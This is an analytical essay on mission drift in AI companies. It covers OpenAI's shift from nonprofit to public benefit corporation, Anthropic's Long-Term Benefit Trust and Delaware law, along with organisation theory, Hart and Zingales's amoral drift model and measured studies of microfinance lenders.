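# Mission drift in AI organisations: what it is, the public cases, and how to tell it from strategic change

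## What it means for an AI organisation to have a mission

Mission drift occurs when an organisation's conduct departs from its stated purpose. The idea developed in the study of charities and social enterprises, where writers still disagree about whether drift has to be gradual, unintended or harmful. Since 2023, legal scholars have applied it to companies that develop artificial intelligence, several of which began with a written promise to work for the public.

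OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the best-known case. Its mission, as worded in OpenAI's *Our structure*, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI has used "AGI" for AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The company says the mission still guides everything it does, but its funding, legal form and ownership have all changed. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* reports that Microsoft's investment had passed $13 billion by 2024. In October 2025, in what OpenAI calls its recapitalisation, the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no ceiling on what investors can earn. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received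 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint every director, while Microsoft received about 27 per cent of the shares. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the company was valued at $852 billion and had filed confidential papers for a stock-market listing.

OpenAI has drifted from its mission only if it once had a purpose definite enough that some conduct would be a departure from it. It must then have given up part of that purpose or adopted arrangements that no longer serve it. The departure must also show in what OpenAI does, because a company can rewrite its charter without behaving differently.

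### Ends and means

An organisation's mission is the end it exists to bring about. Its means are the things it does because it expects them to serve that end, and would drop if something else worked better. In practice, it can be hard to tell the two apart.

Suppose a society forms to bring clean water to a valley through free public wells. Twenty years later the wells are running low, so the society borrows from a bank, lays pipes to every village and charges households a monthly fee to repay the loan. If its purpose was to provide clean water, the wells and the absence of a fee were both means, and the society has found a better way to do its job. But if it was founded to provide water that nobody has to pay for, it betrayed that purpose when it sent the first bill. Determining which purpose it had requires evidence of what the founders promised and what the donors thought they were paying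 for, rather than engineers' reports.

Facts still matter under the generous reading. If a third of the valley cannot afford the fee and goes back to drinking from the river, the pipes have failed as a means, whatever the society intended. If the society later turns down a cheap new spring because free water would cut its income, the fee is no longer a means of providing water.

OpenAI's founding papers are similarly open to interpretation. Its 2015 certificate of incorporation, quoted in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, states that its technology "will benefit the public" and that the corporation will seek to open-source it "when applicable". TheAI company's qualifier suggests that openness is a means, but a donor who gave money because the research would be open might reasonably have seen openness as part of the purpose. It is also unclear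 whether freedom from commercial pressure and safety are means or part of the purpose. OpenAI's mission statement in its tax filings used to mention both and no longer does. Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, treats both as part of the purpose and concludes that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products.

OpenAI treats its legal form as a tool for advancing its mission. *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, published in December 2024, argues roughly that the work needs more capital than anyone had imagined, that investors at that scale want conventional shares, and that a company with conventional shares is therefore the best structure for the mission. After the recapitalisation, OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* described the organisation as still a nonprofit "dedicated to that same mission". OpenAI did face pressure from investors. Ebrahim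 notes that a $6.6 billion funding round in late 2024 would have turned into debt unless OpenAI converted, though OpenAI had agreed to that term.

I think the weak point in this defence is a missing premise, and not any obvious falsehood.

The argument shows that ordinary shares help OpenAI raise money and build AGI, but the mission is about who benefits from AGI. The shares serve that mission only if AGI is more likely to benefit people widely when OpenAI builds it with this kind of investor than if OpenAI stays smaller, and that is hard to test.

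The Foundation's new wealth is better evidence for the defence. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), an extract from a New York Times report on a tax filing, puts the nonprofit's funds at about $14 million at the start of 2025 and its stake in the company at $167 billion by the end of the year. Comparing the two figures somewhat overstates the gain, because the nonprofit already had a claim on profits above the investors' cap, which the $14 million doesn't include.

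The broader a mission is, the fewer actions can contradict it, and a mission that covers "all of humanity" is very broad. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), doubts that people inside the "Silicon Valley bubble" even ask how to measure public benefit, because they already believe their work provides it.

### Legal forms and who can enforce a purpose

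An organisation's legal form largely determines whether anyone can hold it to its purpose. The rules below are mostly those of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated.

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who must seek to maximise the company's long-run value to shareholders and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. Shareholders enforce this duty by voting and suing. Nobody can enforce a social purpose that appears only in a slogan. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but, as Ortutay notes, the words had no legal force. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter. Its directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to police a public square, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties.

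A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to the organisation's purposes, and typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. Some states may let donors sue as well, but Delaware does not.

A charitable trust is a legal duty to use donated assets only for the charitable purpose they were given for. The duty attaches to the assets, so it can survive a restructuring of the organisation that holds them. The attorney general again usually enforces it, because the beneficiary is the public at large, which cannot sue as a single plaintiff.

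Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which has a declared aim but no particular beneficiaries. It holds a special class of shares that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of stockholders can sue to enforce the trust. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that stockholders might sue trustees who hurt the company but are unlikely to sue trustees who allow something unsafe and profitable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

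No statute provides for a capped-profit company. OpenAI created one in 2019 through contracts that limited investors' returns and directed anything above the limit to the nonprofit. One of these, a partnership agreement, put the charitable purpose ahead of profit. The parties to the contracts, above all the nonprofit's board, were responsible for enforcing them, with the attorney general as a backstop. It is unclear how much the cap restrained anyone, because the two sources calculate it differently. The Harvard chapter applies a limit of 100 times to Microsoft's whole $13 billion, which gives $1.3 trillion. Ebrahim applies the limit to the initial investment of $1 billion, which gives $100 billion. A 27 per cent holding at the June 2026 valuation would be worth about $230 billion, well above Ebrahim's figure but far below the Harvard chapter's.

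A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a public benefit written into its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Only shareholders, not the affected people or the wider public, can sue over this balancing. They must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At OpenAI's June 2026 valuation, 2 per cent is about $17 billion, so a listing would allow far more shareholders to sue. The OpenAI Foundation already holds enough shares, but it would be suing a board made up largely of its own directors. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critics' campaign page, counts nine of the Foundation's eleven directors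 on both boards.

A shareholder who gets into court then faces a standard that is lenient towards directors. The statute protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes the first written decision on how this works when control of a PBC changes hands. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the directors, unlike those of an ordinary company, need not pursue the highest price to the exclusion of everything else. It also dismissed the shareholders' claim, because they had conceded that the directors had no conflict of interest and had challenged only the financial side of the deal. The form therefore gives directors room to protect a mission but puts very little pressure on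 those who don't want to.

### The organisations

The cases come from six organisations. OpenAI, founded in 2015, consists of a nonprofit foundation and the Delaware PBC it controls. Both say their purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, also a Delaware PBC, in 2021. Its purpose, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Google DeepMind began in London in 2010 as the independent company DeepMind and now belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed company. Its stated purpose is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Meta, also an ordinary listed company, began in 2004 as Facebook, started by Mark Zuckerberg and fellow students. It has long described its purpose as connecting people, and since 2025 it has also promised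 "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of understanding the universe. It is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX, which is a Texas corporation according to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, works to keep the arrival of smarter-than-human AI from ending badly for humanity.

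### Kinds of evidence

Theories that predict mission drift each assume a particular setting. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to describe how a listed company with many small shareholders loses its social aims under pressure from the market for its shares. OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held when they made their early changes. The Harvard chapter therefore attributes the pressure to "superstakeholders": employees, suppliers and partners with large stakes in future profits. AI companies are now moving closer to the setting Hart and Zingales describe. SpaceX raised $75 billion on the stock market in June 2026, as Ruwitch (2026) reported in *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put Anthropic's total in November at $81.3 billion. Even so, Anthropic's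 founders hold 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, so a hostile bidder would have little to gain.

Quantitative studies can show how often mission drift happens and which factors accompany it, but they cover other industries. For instance, research on foundation-owned companies suggests that some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers helps protect the mission. If that finding applied to OpenAI, it would count against its overlapping boards. But most foundation-owned companies are European, and the United States has had very few since the 1970s.

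Documents such as charters, tax forms and prospectuses have fixed dates and exact words, so changes are easy to spot. But organisations write them for an audience. Mowshowitz, for example, thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal business to investors.

Case histories can show the order of events and what people said they were doing. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days, after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the aim had been to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. We can learn from the episode who held power that week, but not what OpenAI would have become if the firing had stood.

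Legal findings rest on sworn testimony and documents that outsiders would otherwise never see, but courts decide only the questions they need to. Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to undo OpenAI's conversion, and the case reached a federal jury in 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case on that ground without ruling on whether OpenAI had abandoned its purpose.

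## How organisation theory defines and explains mission drift

Sociologists described organisations losing their purposes long before management scholars took up the term "mission drift". They studied political parties, government offices and charities, and attributed the loss to change in some organisations and to a refusal to change in others.

### Goal displacement and goal succession

Robert Michels studied Europe's socialist parties and trade unions in the years before the First World War. These movements sought equality, and at first they controlled their leaders closely. *Oligarchy*, an extract from his book *Political Parties*, gives the example of the Italian farmworkers' leagues, where a chief needed four-fifths of the votes to win office and could negotiate with employers only with a written authority signed by every member. Larger organisations could not work like that because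 they needed people who knew the law and could speak in public, so they hired and trained professionals. The professionals became hard to replace, and members then put up with leaders who openly contradicted the movement's principles.

Michels reports that even the most radical socialists accepted this, because they thought organisation was the only way to reach socialism and so mattered more than democracy inside the party. That reasoning makes it easy to treat anything that keeps the organisation going as a service to the cause. Michels expected ordinary growth to make even the most revolutionary party conservative, and he called the rule of leaders over members a sociological law. His examples came mostly from one family of movements, which is limited evidence for such general claims.

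The American sociologist Robert Merton used the phrase "displacement of goals" for something narrower. Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, describes an office that trains its staff to be devoted to its rules because it needs them to be reliable. Eventually the staff follow the rules for their own sake, and they cannot adapt when a case arises that the rule-makers did not foresee. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because the expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence that the law required, although he had spent that time on an American ship and at an American base.

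The officials Merton describes go wrong by failing to change course. An AI company that kept a safety rule after it had stopped reducing any danger would be an example of what he calls goal displacement. Dropping the rule might serve the company's purpose better. Critics who cite an abandoned commitment as evidence of mission drift therefore still have to show that the commitment was doing some good.

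In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Philip Selznick examined outside pressure on an organisation. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development agency, needed local support to survive, so it gave established farming interests a part in its decisions. Selznick called this co-optation. It protected the agency but let those interests steer its farm programme towards better-off farmers.

The March of Dimes is the standard case of an organisation that outlived its purpose. President Franklin Roosevelt created it in January 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, and Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission* quotes its mission as "to lead, direct, and unify the fight" against polio. Its fundraising helped to produce effective vaccines in the mid-1950s, which left it with a large body of volunteers whose work was largely done. According to EBSCO's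 *March of Dimes begins*, in 1958 it turned to birth defects, premature birth and infant mortality instead of ending its appeals. David Sills had published *The Volunteers*, a study of the foundation's volunteers, the year before. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes the foundation's problem as what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have finished the job.

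Sociologists call this goal succession, in which an organisation openly adopts a new purpose because it has achieved the old one or can no longer achieve it. The change of 1958 is hard to call a betrayal, since the foundation did not neglect polio to make it. A sceptic could still say that a charity with an excellent fundraising operation went looking for another disease, so that its means determined its purpose. Both descriptions fit the facts, and choosing between them would require evidence about why the trustees made the change and whether another organisation would have made better use of the volunteers. The March of Dimes now presents its history as one continuous effort to help people in great need, a description so general that the 1958 change does not count as a break.

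OpenAI has not asked for this defence. It says its purpose has never changed.

### Mission creep, hypocrisy and broken promises

People who accuse an organisation of mission drift sometimes have a different complaint. The society that set out to bring clean water to a valley is again an example.

If an organisation that pipes water to villages also starts running buses between them, and the water supply is unaffected, that is mission creep. The organisation has added a purpose without giving one up. Creep becomes drift once the buses use up money needed for the pipes.

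Suppose instead that the founders always meant to build a profitable monopoly, and talked about clean water only to get their permits. They would be hypocrites, but the society would not have drifted, because its conduct matched its real aim from the start. Telling hypocrisy from drift requires evidence about the founders' early intentions, which is often thin. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* asks whether OpenAI's founders were ever really committed to safe development and concludes that there may be no easy answer.

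The society might also have promised never to borrow, and then borrowed to lay pipes that reached everyone. The villagers who relied on the promise would have a grievance, and perhaps a legal claim, but the society would not have drifted, because it still served its purpose. A society could also drift without breaking any promise. If it always repaired the pipes of whoever complained loudest, it could leave the poorest villages dry within ten years.

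Whether mission drift must be unintentional is disputed. *Mission Drift What Leads and How to Avoid* describes it as a change in an organisation's preferences and behaviour that is usually not a conscious choice. A definition that required drift to be unconscious would be a poor one, because people can abandon a purpose deliberately. It would also automatically exclude OpenAI's restructuring, which the company announced and argued for in public.

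### Drift as a gap that outsiders perceive

The most developed theory of mission drift, from Grimes, Williams and Zhao's *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), allows for deliberate change. It separates an organisation's identity (what its members think is central and distinctive about it) from its image (what outsiders think of it). The theory defines mission drift as a perceived discontinuity between the organisation's actions and its image. Outsiders form expectations from mission statements and past behaviour, and they see drift when the organisation does something that doesn't match them.

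The process starts with conflicting values. Grimes and colleagues use the term "values-based complexity" for the many changing and sometimes incompatible ideas, inside and around any organisation, of what is worth doing. They cite a study of how enrolment management, a seemingly mundane administrative technique, brought market values into American liberal arts colleges that had organised themselves around teaching. Such conflicts divide people's attention and make it less clear what success would be, so the organisation becomes more likely to act in ways that break with its past.

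How far leaders coordinate such actions depends on what Grimes and colleagues call mindfulness, roughly the quality of an organisation's attention to unfamiliar signals. Shell has used scenario planning for half a century to consider plausible futures as well as probable ones, which allowed it to change in a coordinated way. Nike's leaders in the 1990s had only loose control over the supply-chain decisions that activists later exposed.

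The actions also differ in whether they change the core of the business, meaning what it offers and to whom, or only its periphery, such as its choice of suppliers. Grimes and colleagues think this depends on how much freedom leaders have over resources, and that the relationship is U-shaped, with core changes more likely when leaders have very little freedom or a great deal. An organisation with very little freedom needs money from people who may want something else, so it alters its core to please them. One with a great deal of spare money can afford pet projects. Grimes and colleagues give the example of America Online (AOL), whose chief executive bought Time Warner for $165 billion after investors had pushed AOL's share price to record highs. An organisation in the middle has enough money to resist outside pressure but little to spare for pet projects, so it tends to change only its periphery.

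The idea is appealing but difficult to test on AI companies, because it depends on resources relative to requirements. A laboratory with $10 billion in the bank is rich by ordinary standards, but poor if its next model will cost $20 billion. An observer could place it at either end of the curve, and the theory predicts a change to the core at both ends. The claim would fail if organisations with adequate but not abundant funds changed their core as often as the rest. Grimes and colleagues do not measure this. Their article proposes a theory and illustrates it with company stories, but does not test it.

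Audiences then judge separately whether the organisation is authentic, meaning it acts in character, and whether it is responsive to the world around it. A company can do well on one and badly on the other. Blockbuster, the video rental chain, for example, stayed in character by trying to buy its main rival, Hollywood Video, while its customers moved to DVDs by post.

Coordination is supposed to protect authenticity, because outsiders see a planned change as an extension of the organisation and an unplanned one as a lapse. Google's stated mission was to organise the world's information, yet its moves into robotics and health struck people as deliberate growth. General Motors looked as if nobody was in charge when it sold some Chevrolets for about $50,000, in many cases more than it charged for a Cadillac, and others for about $15,000, in competition with its own cheaper brands. Changes to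 the core are supposed to help with responsiveness, because they show that the organisation has noticed how much its surroundings have changed. People admired Netflix for adapting when it began making its own programmes. Liz Claiborne, which made formal office clothes for women, responded to the spread of casual dress with piecemeal adjustments and went into decline.

Organisations accused of drift respond with what Grimes and colleagues call mission work. They start with presentation. They may play the action down, argue that it fits the existing mission, or describe themselves more broadly so that both the old business and the new one fit. Tesla Motors, for example, became Tesla when it moved into batteries and energy. If that fails, they change how they govern themselves. Nike adopted a code of conduct for suppliers and published data about them, and Disney released films for older audiences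 under a separate name, Touchstone.

An organisation that looks unresponsive can also use decoupling, which means setting up something visible to show that it cares while shielding its main business from any effect. Grimes and colleagues mention oil companies that advertise their alternative energy far out of proportion to its place in the business. An outsider looking at a company's new safety committee or ethics board would therefore want to know whether it has ever stopped the company from doing something.

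### The dispute over what a mission is

In *Anchors Aweigh?*, Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) call this theory a clear advance but think it rests on too simple an idea of a mission. In their view, Grimes and colleagues assume that an organisation has one purpose, which everyone who matters to it understands and accepts. Many organisations have several. A mission may be singular, with one purpose; segregated, with different purposes in different operating units; or integrated, with several purposes that the organisation tries to combine.

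Drift is fairly easy to recognise when an organisation has one purpose. In a segregated organisation, each unit has its own audience, so groups can disagree about whether the same decision is faithful to the mission. Drift is even harder to recognise when the mission is integrated, because there is no agreed standard for judging it. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues imagine a nanotechnology start-up that puts more effort into basic research. The company might be neglecting its commercial purpose or investing in future products. Outsiders will judge this by whether they accept the company's "theory of integration", its account of how its purposes support one another. OpenAI's argument that conventional shares serve its mission is one such theory, and people who reject it see drift in the same events that its supporters see as progress.

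The objection also applies to the causes of drift. Grimes and colleagues argue that conflicting values push an organisation into inconsistent behaviour. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues reply that in an organisation with several purposes, conflict may help preserve them all, since each purpose needs a group that cares about it and will resist its neglect. In the original theory, constant quarrels between an AI company's safety researchers and sales staff would be a source of drift, but in the revised theory the danger would come when the quarrels stopped because one side had left. The second account seems more plausible for a company that claims to pursue safety and profit together, because it explains how one aim could disappear without anyone deciding to drop it.

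Varendh-Mansson and colleagues also criticise the theory for blurring drift with strategic change. Earlier writers had used "drift" for a slow, unintended process that people often recognise only in retrospect. If a well-planned change of direction also counts, it isn't clear what the word adds.

The two groups also make opposite predictions about blame. Grimes and colleagues expect audiences to be more forgiving when a change looks intentional. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues cite research on violated expectations showing that people tend to overlook or forgive accidental departures and punish deliberate ones. They make an exception for integrated missions, where a deliberate change may be received better if the audience accepts the reasoning behind it. Their example is microfinance, the business of making small loans to poor people. Nobel Peace Prize winner Muhammad Yunus attacked lenders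 for becoming for-profit companies. The criticism receded, they say, as defenders argued that the industry needed public capital to reach enough poor borrowers. This one episode can't settle the disagreement, and it partly supports both views, because the deliberate change drew harsh criticism that a justification then softened. Comparing reactions to planned and unplanned departures of similar size would be a better test.

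In *Beyond hybridity* (2020), Grimes, Williams and Zhao replied that their 2019 article had already dealt with the charge that they assumed a single purpose. They also argued that all organisations have conflicting values, including those that don't mix social and commercial aims. They have a point, since the 2019 article describes rival factions at length, including engineers at Ford whose inventions the finance department kept blocking. But factions that disagree about what to do are different from a mission with two parts, which needs some rule for trading one part against the other before people can say which actions depart from it. Showing that every organisation contains disagreement doesn't supply that rule.

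### Perception and conduct

Facebook gave phone makers and other device companies access to large amounts of users' personal information without the users' knowledge. Grimes and colleagues present this as an example of mission drift, relying on a 2018 investigation by journalists. But their definition, taken strictly, implies that the data sharing became drift only when outsiders found out about it.

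If drift is only a perception, other odd results follow. A company that hid its conduct well enough would never drift. A false accusation would create drift if enough people believed it, and a good advertising campaign could end it. A company could also have drifted according to its critics but not its customers, and no further fact could settle which group was right.

Grimes and colleagues set out to build a theory about reputation, so none of this is a problem for them. Their theory explains when people will accuse an organisation of drifting and how the organisation is likely to respond. But their definition is the wrong one for deciding whether OpenAI has departed from its purpose, because a donor's complaint doesn't become stronger when more people hear about it. To decide that, drift has to mean that an organisation's conduct has departed from its purpose, even if people notice late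 or never. Outsiders' expectations are still useful evidence, because they help to show what the organisation led people to believe.

### Dependence on whoever supplies the resources

An organisation depends on others for money, skilled people and permissions, and those who control these resources gain influence over it even if they own none of it. Grimes and colleagues take this idea, called resource dependence, from work by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik. Universities, for example, answer to regulators, accreditors, ranking agencies, journals and students. When such groups want different things, leaders tend to shift their attention towards whoever controls most of the resources. This can happen without greed or cynicism, because funders comment on plans and leaders revise them in response.

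The theory fits OpenAI's turn from donors to investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that a start-up usually can't borrow large sums because banks doubt it will survive to repay them. Much of Microsoft's investment is thought to have come as credit for computing power rather than cash, which made Microsoft OpenAI's supplier as well as its investor. Sam Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

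Dependence doesn't always lead to drift, since a funder may want exactly what the organisation wants. An organisation that lives on donations also depends on its donors, just as a company depends on its investors. The theory predicts that if a company does depart from its purpose, it will move towards the interests of whoever would be hardest to replace.

### Amoral drift

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) ask why a listed company might behave worse than the people who own it. Shareholders are ordinary people, some of whom pay extra for an electric car or fair-trade coffee and who might therefore be expected to want the same restraint from companies they own. Hart and Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way a takeover bid can still push a company into conduct that most of its shareholders would vote against.

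Their model has a company that can operate in a clean or a dirty way. In their example the clean way earns $100 and does no damage, while the dirty way earns $150 and causes $60 of pollution. Society does better with the clean way, by $100 to $90. Each shareholder gives the damage a weight, λ, between 0 and 1, but only for decisions she feels responsible for. She votes for the clean way if

clean profit > dirty profit − λ × damage.

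With these figures that means 100 > 150 − 60λ, so λ must be more than five-sixths.

If those amounts are dollars per share in a company with a million shares, a shareholder with 100 shares and a λ of 0.9 would gain an extra $5,000 from the dirty way. Her share of the damage is $6,000, which she counts as $5,400. If the company holds a vote, she chooses the clean way. Her vote matters only if it decides the result, so she votes as though it will.

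A bidder who cares only about money then offers $120 for every share that anyone will sell, and says that if it wins a majority, it will force out the remaining shareholders at $110. Our shareholder gains by selling whether or not the bid succeeds. If it succeeds, she is $10 a share better off for having sold, or $1,000 in all. If it fails, she still gets $120 a share and can buy her shares back at $100, which leaves her $2,000 ahead.

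She weighs that against her moral cost of $5,400, multiplied by the chance that her 100 shares decide the outcome. If the chance is one in a thousand, the cost comes to $5.40, and she sells. She would keep her shares only if the chance were above around one in five. The other shareholders reason in the same way, so the bid succeeds even if every one of them would have voted against it, and the bidder pays $120 each for shares that will be worth $150.

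No one has a matching incentive to buy a dirty company and clean it up. A public-spirited buyer would have to pay $150 a share for a company that would be worth $100 once it was clean. The buyer would bear the whole loss, while other people enjoyed the cleaner air. Hart and Zingales also assume that doing the right thing brings the buyer no lasting satisfaction that would offset the loss. Takeovers therefore push companies only towards the dirtier, more profitable choice.

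The argument depends on people feeling less responsible as their influence shrinks. Hart and Zingales cite an experiment in which half the subjects preferred to avoid deciding whether to share their winnings. In another, between 10 and 25 per cent of households did not answer the door after a warning that a fundraiser might call. These results show that many people avoid moral decisions, but they are weaker evidence that people who do face a decision feel less responsible when they are less likely to affect the outcome, as the model requires. If enough shareholders refused to sell to a polluter however unlikely they were to affect the outcome individually, they could defeat the bid.

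Hart and Zingales say that the danger has shrunk. Delaware law now makes it difficult to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price. If the bidder had to pay them $120 as well, our shareholder would gain nothing by selling into a bid that she expected to succeed, and a moral concern worth only $5.40 to her would be enough to stop her from selling. Companies also use poison pills, which in practice force a hostile bidder to win a shareholder vote first. The remaining danger comes from the belief among directors and fund managers that they have a duty to maximise the share price, which Hart and Zingales consider mistaken.

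The founders' votes at Anthropic and the Foundation's control of OpenAI's board make hostile bids even less of a threat at either company. Both arrangements resemble remedies that Hart and Zingales discuss for founders who want to keep a company clean. A founder can keep special voting shares, write a mission into the charter, install a board of like-minded people who choose their own successors, or give a large block of shares to a foundation, as at the brewer Carlsberg. Hart and Zingales doubted that courts would do much to enforce a mission statement, and warned that a board nobody can remove will stay in place even when it is incompetent. They trusted shareholder votes more, because a vote has no built-in bias towards either outcome.

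Their treatment of competition has an odd implication for an industry whose members often describe themselves as being in a race. Competition can reduce the profit that owners give up by behaving well, yet leave closing the company as the only way to do so. Suppose a company can make a million units at $6 each by a dirty method or $8 each by a clean one. At a market price of $10, choosing the clean method costs its owners $2 million in profit. If competition pushes the price down to $7, the clean method loses money on every unit and the dirty one earns only $1 million. Owners who refuse to use the dirty method would then close the company and give up that $1 million.

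Hart and Zingales acknowledge that their calculation leaves out how much managers and employees may care about keeping the company alive, which could be a great deal. The calculation also assumes that the company's exit removes the harm. If there is one dirty rival, a company that insists on the clean method may lose the market to that rival, which may do more damage. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do something bad that others would do anyway. An AI company that stays in a dangerous race because a less careful rival might otherwise win is assuming that it is acceptable.

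### Superstakeholders

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* blames drift at privately held AI companies on superstakeholders, whose interest in profit comes from being paid in shares. Start-ups have little cash, so they give shares to people whose scarce skills or equipment let them demand a lot. An employee who earns only a salary wants her employer to be stable, but a riskier and more profitable strategy becomes more attractive once she holds shares that could make her rich. If she works in AI, fear of losing her job does little to restrain her, because another company will hire her at once.

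OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to limit the power of shareholders, but they gave a large interest in future profits to staff and suppliers who could stop the companies from functioning. In February 2024, OpenAI employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, compared with $29 billion the year before. The chapter interprets Altman's return in 2023, after pressure from staff and Microsoft, as a result of this arrangement, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

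The chapter keeps the name "amoral drift" but describes a different mechanism from Hart and Zingales's. Their shareholder sells because her choice has almost no effect on the outcome, whereas Microsoft's choices could decide whether OpenAI survived. By Hart and Zingales's reasoning, someone with that much influence should give full weight to any harm. The superstakeholder argument therefore needs the further assumption that superstakeholders care little about the harm or don't believe in it. That may be reasonable for a large listed supplier. It is less obviously so for employees, some of whom may have joined because of the mission. However, an employee who adds her name to a letter that hundreds of colleagues have signed is in the same position as the small shareholder, because her signature has almost no effect.

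The chapter suggests two ways to change the incentives. A company could give staff more shares if it meets safety goals and fewer if it doesn't. It could also raise money through debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute everyone else's holding and give them a reason to object. But safety is hard to measure, and a typical three-year award would pay out long before some dangers appeared. The debt needs lenders who will accept a low return for the sake of the mission, and there may be too few of them.

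The chapter's argument predicts drift at almost every AI start-up, including Anthropic as well as OpenAI, because such companies commonly pay staff in shares and rely on larger companies for computing power. But causes that almost every company shares can't explain why one gives up more of its purpose than another. To explain the difference, the theory would have to predict more drift where employees hold bigger unsold stakes, or where a single supplier controls the computing power.

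The order of events at OpenAI also fits the superstakeholder explanation poorly. Employees received shares when they moved into the for-profit subsidiary, so their shares can't have been the reason for creating it. The need for capital better explains why the subsidiary was created, though superstakeholders may still help explain why that change was so hard to reverse.

Several findings would count against the theory. A company might repeatedly turn down large profits for the sake of its purpose and still keep its staff and suppliers. Doing so once would prove little, because a reputation for restraint can attract customers and recruits, but a long run of costly refusals would be hard to reconcile with the theory. Employees might also use their power against drift by threatening to leave unless the company kept a safety commitment. Drift in a nonprofit that pays only salaries would be weaker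 evidence, because it would show that drift can happen without superstakeholders but not that superstakeholders are harmless.

Even in 2023, staff may have backed Altman out of loyalty, or because they thought the mission needed him, rather than to protect the value of their shares. Their threat to resign is consistent with any of these motives. It would help to know whether employees with few shares signed the letter as readily as those with many.

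Stock-market listings could also test whether superstakeholders are the main cause of drift. Employees who can sell their shares freely have less to gain from the company's future profits, so if the theory is right, pressure from staff should ease as they sell. Anthropic is a good case to study because the threat of a hostile takeover can't explain any drift there.

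## What measured studies of lenders and hospitals found

AI organisations are too few and too young for a statistical test of these theories, but researchers have measured mission drift in two older fields, microfinance and American hospitals. In both, many nonprofits became for-profit companies while others doing the same work stayed nonprofit.

### Loan size as a sign of drift

Microfinance began in the 1970s as a donor-funded charitable activity. In 1992 the Bolivian charity PRODEM became a shareholder-owned bank, BancoSol, and other lenders followed. Muhammad Yunus attacked such conversions. He also claimed that better-off clients crowd out poorer ones in any credit scheme, which researchers could check.

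Poverty is hard to measure, so most researchers look at average loan size, the total a lender has lent divided by its number of borrowers. Poor people generally borrow small sums, so a rising average suggests that the lender has moved to richer clients. Some researchers also check whether the lender still lends to women, villagers and groups whose members vouch for one another.

Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, used rating agencies' data on 379 lenders in 74 countries from 1998 to 2008. They compared one year with another and older lenders with younger ones, but had no separate comparison group. The average loan was smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although income per head in developing countries had nearly doubled, and older lenders did not make larger loans than new ones. Lending to groups and villages grew. Only a weaker preference for female clients suggested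 drift, and they found no evidence of it in the industry as a whole.

Average loans rose with the profit a lender made per client, which was evidence of the pressure Yunus feared. But they also rose with costs per client, and on a common scale the effect of costs was about one and a half times as large. A lender could therefore pursue profit and keep its poor clients if it cut costs fast enough.

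Three problems weaken the finding of no drift. Lenders seek ratings mainly to attract outside funding, so a sample of rated lenders leaves out those that don't want such funding. Mersland and Strøm acknowledge that average loan size may have fallen because lenders with small loans entered the dataset late. They also typically had only four years of figures for each lender, too few to show a slow change inside one organisation.

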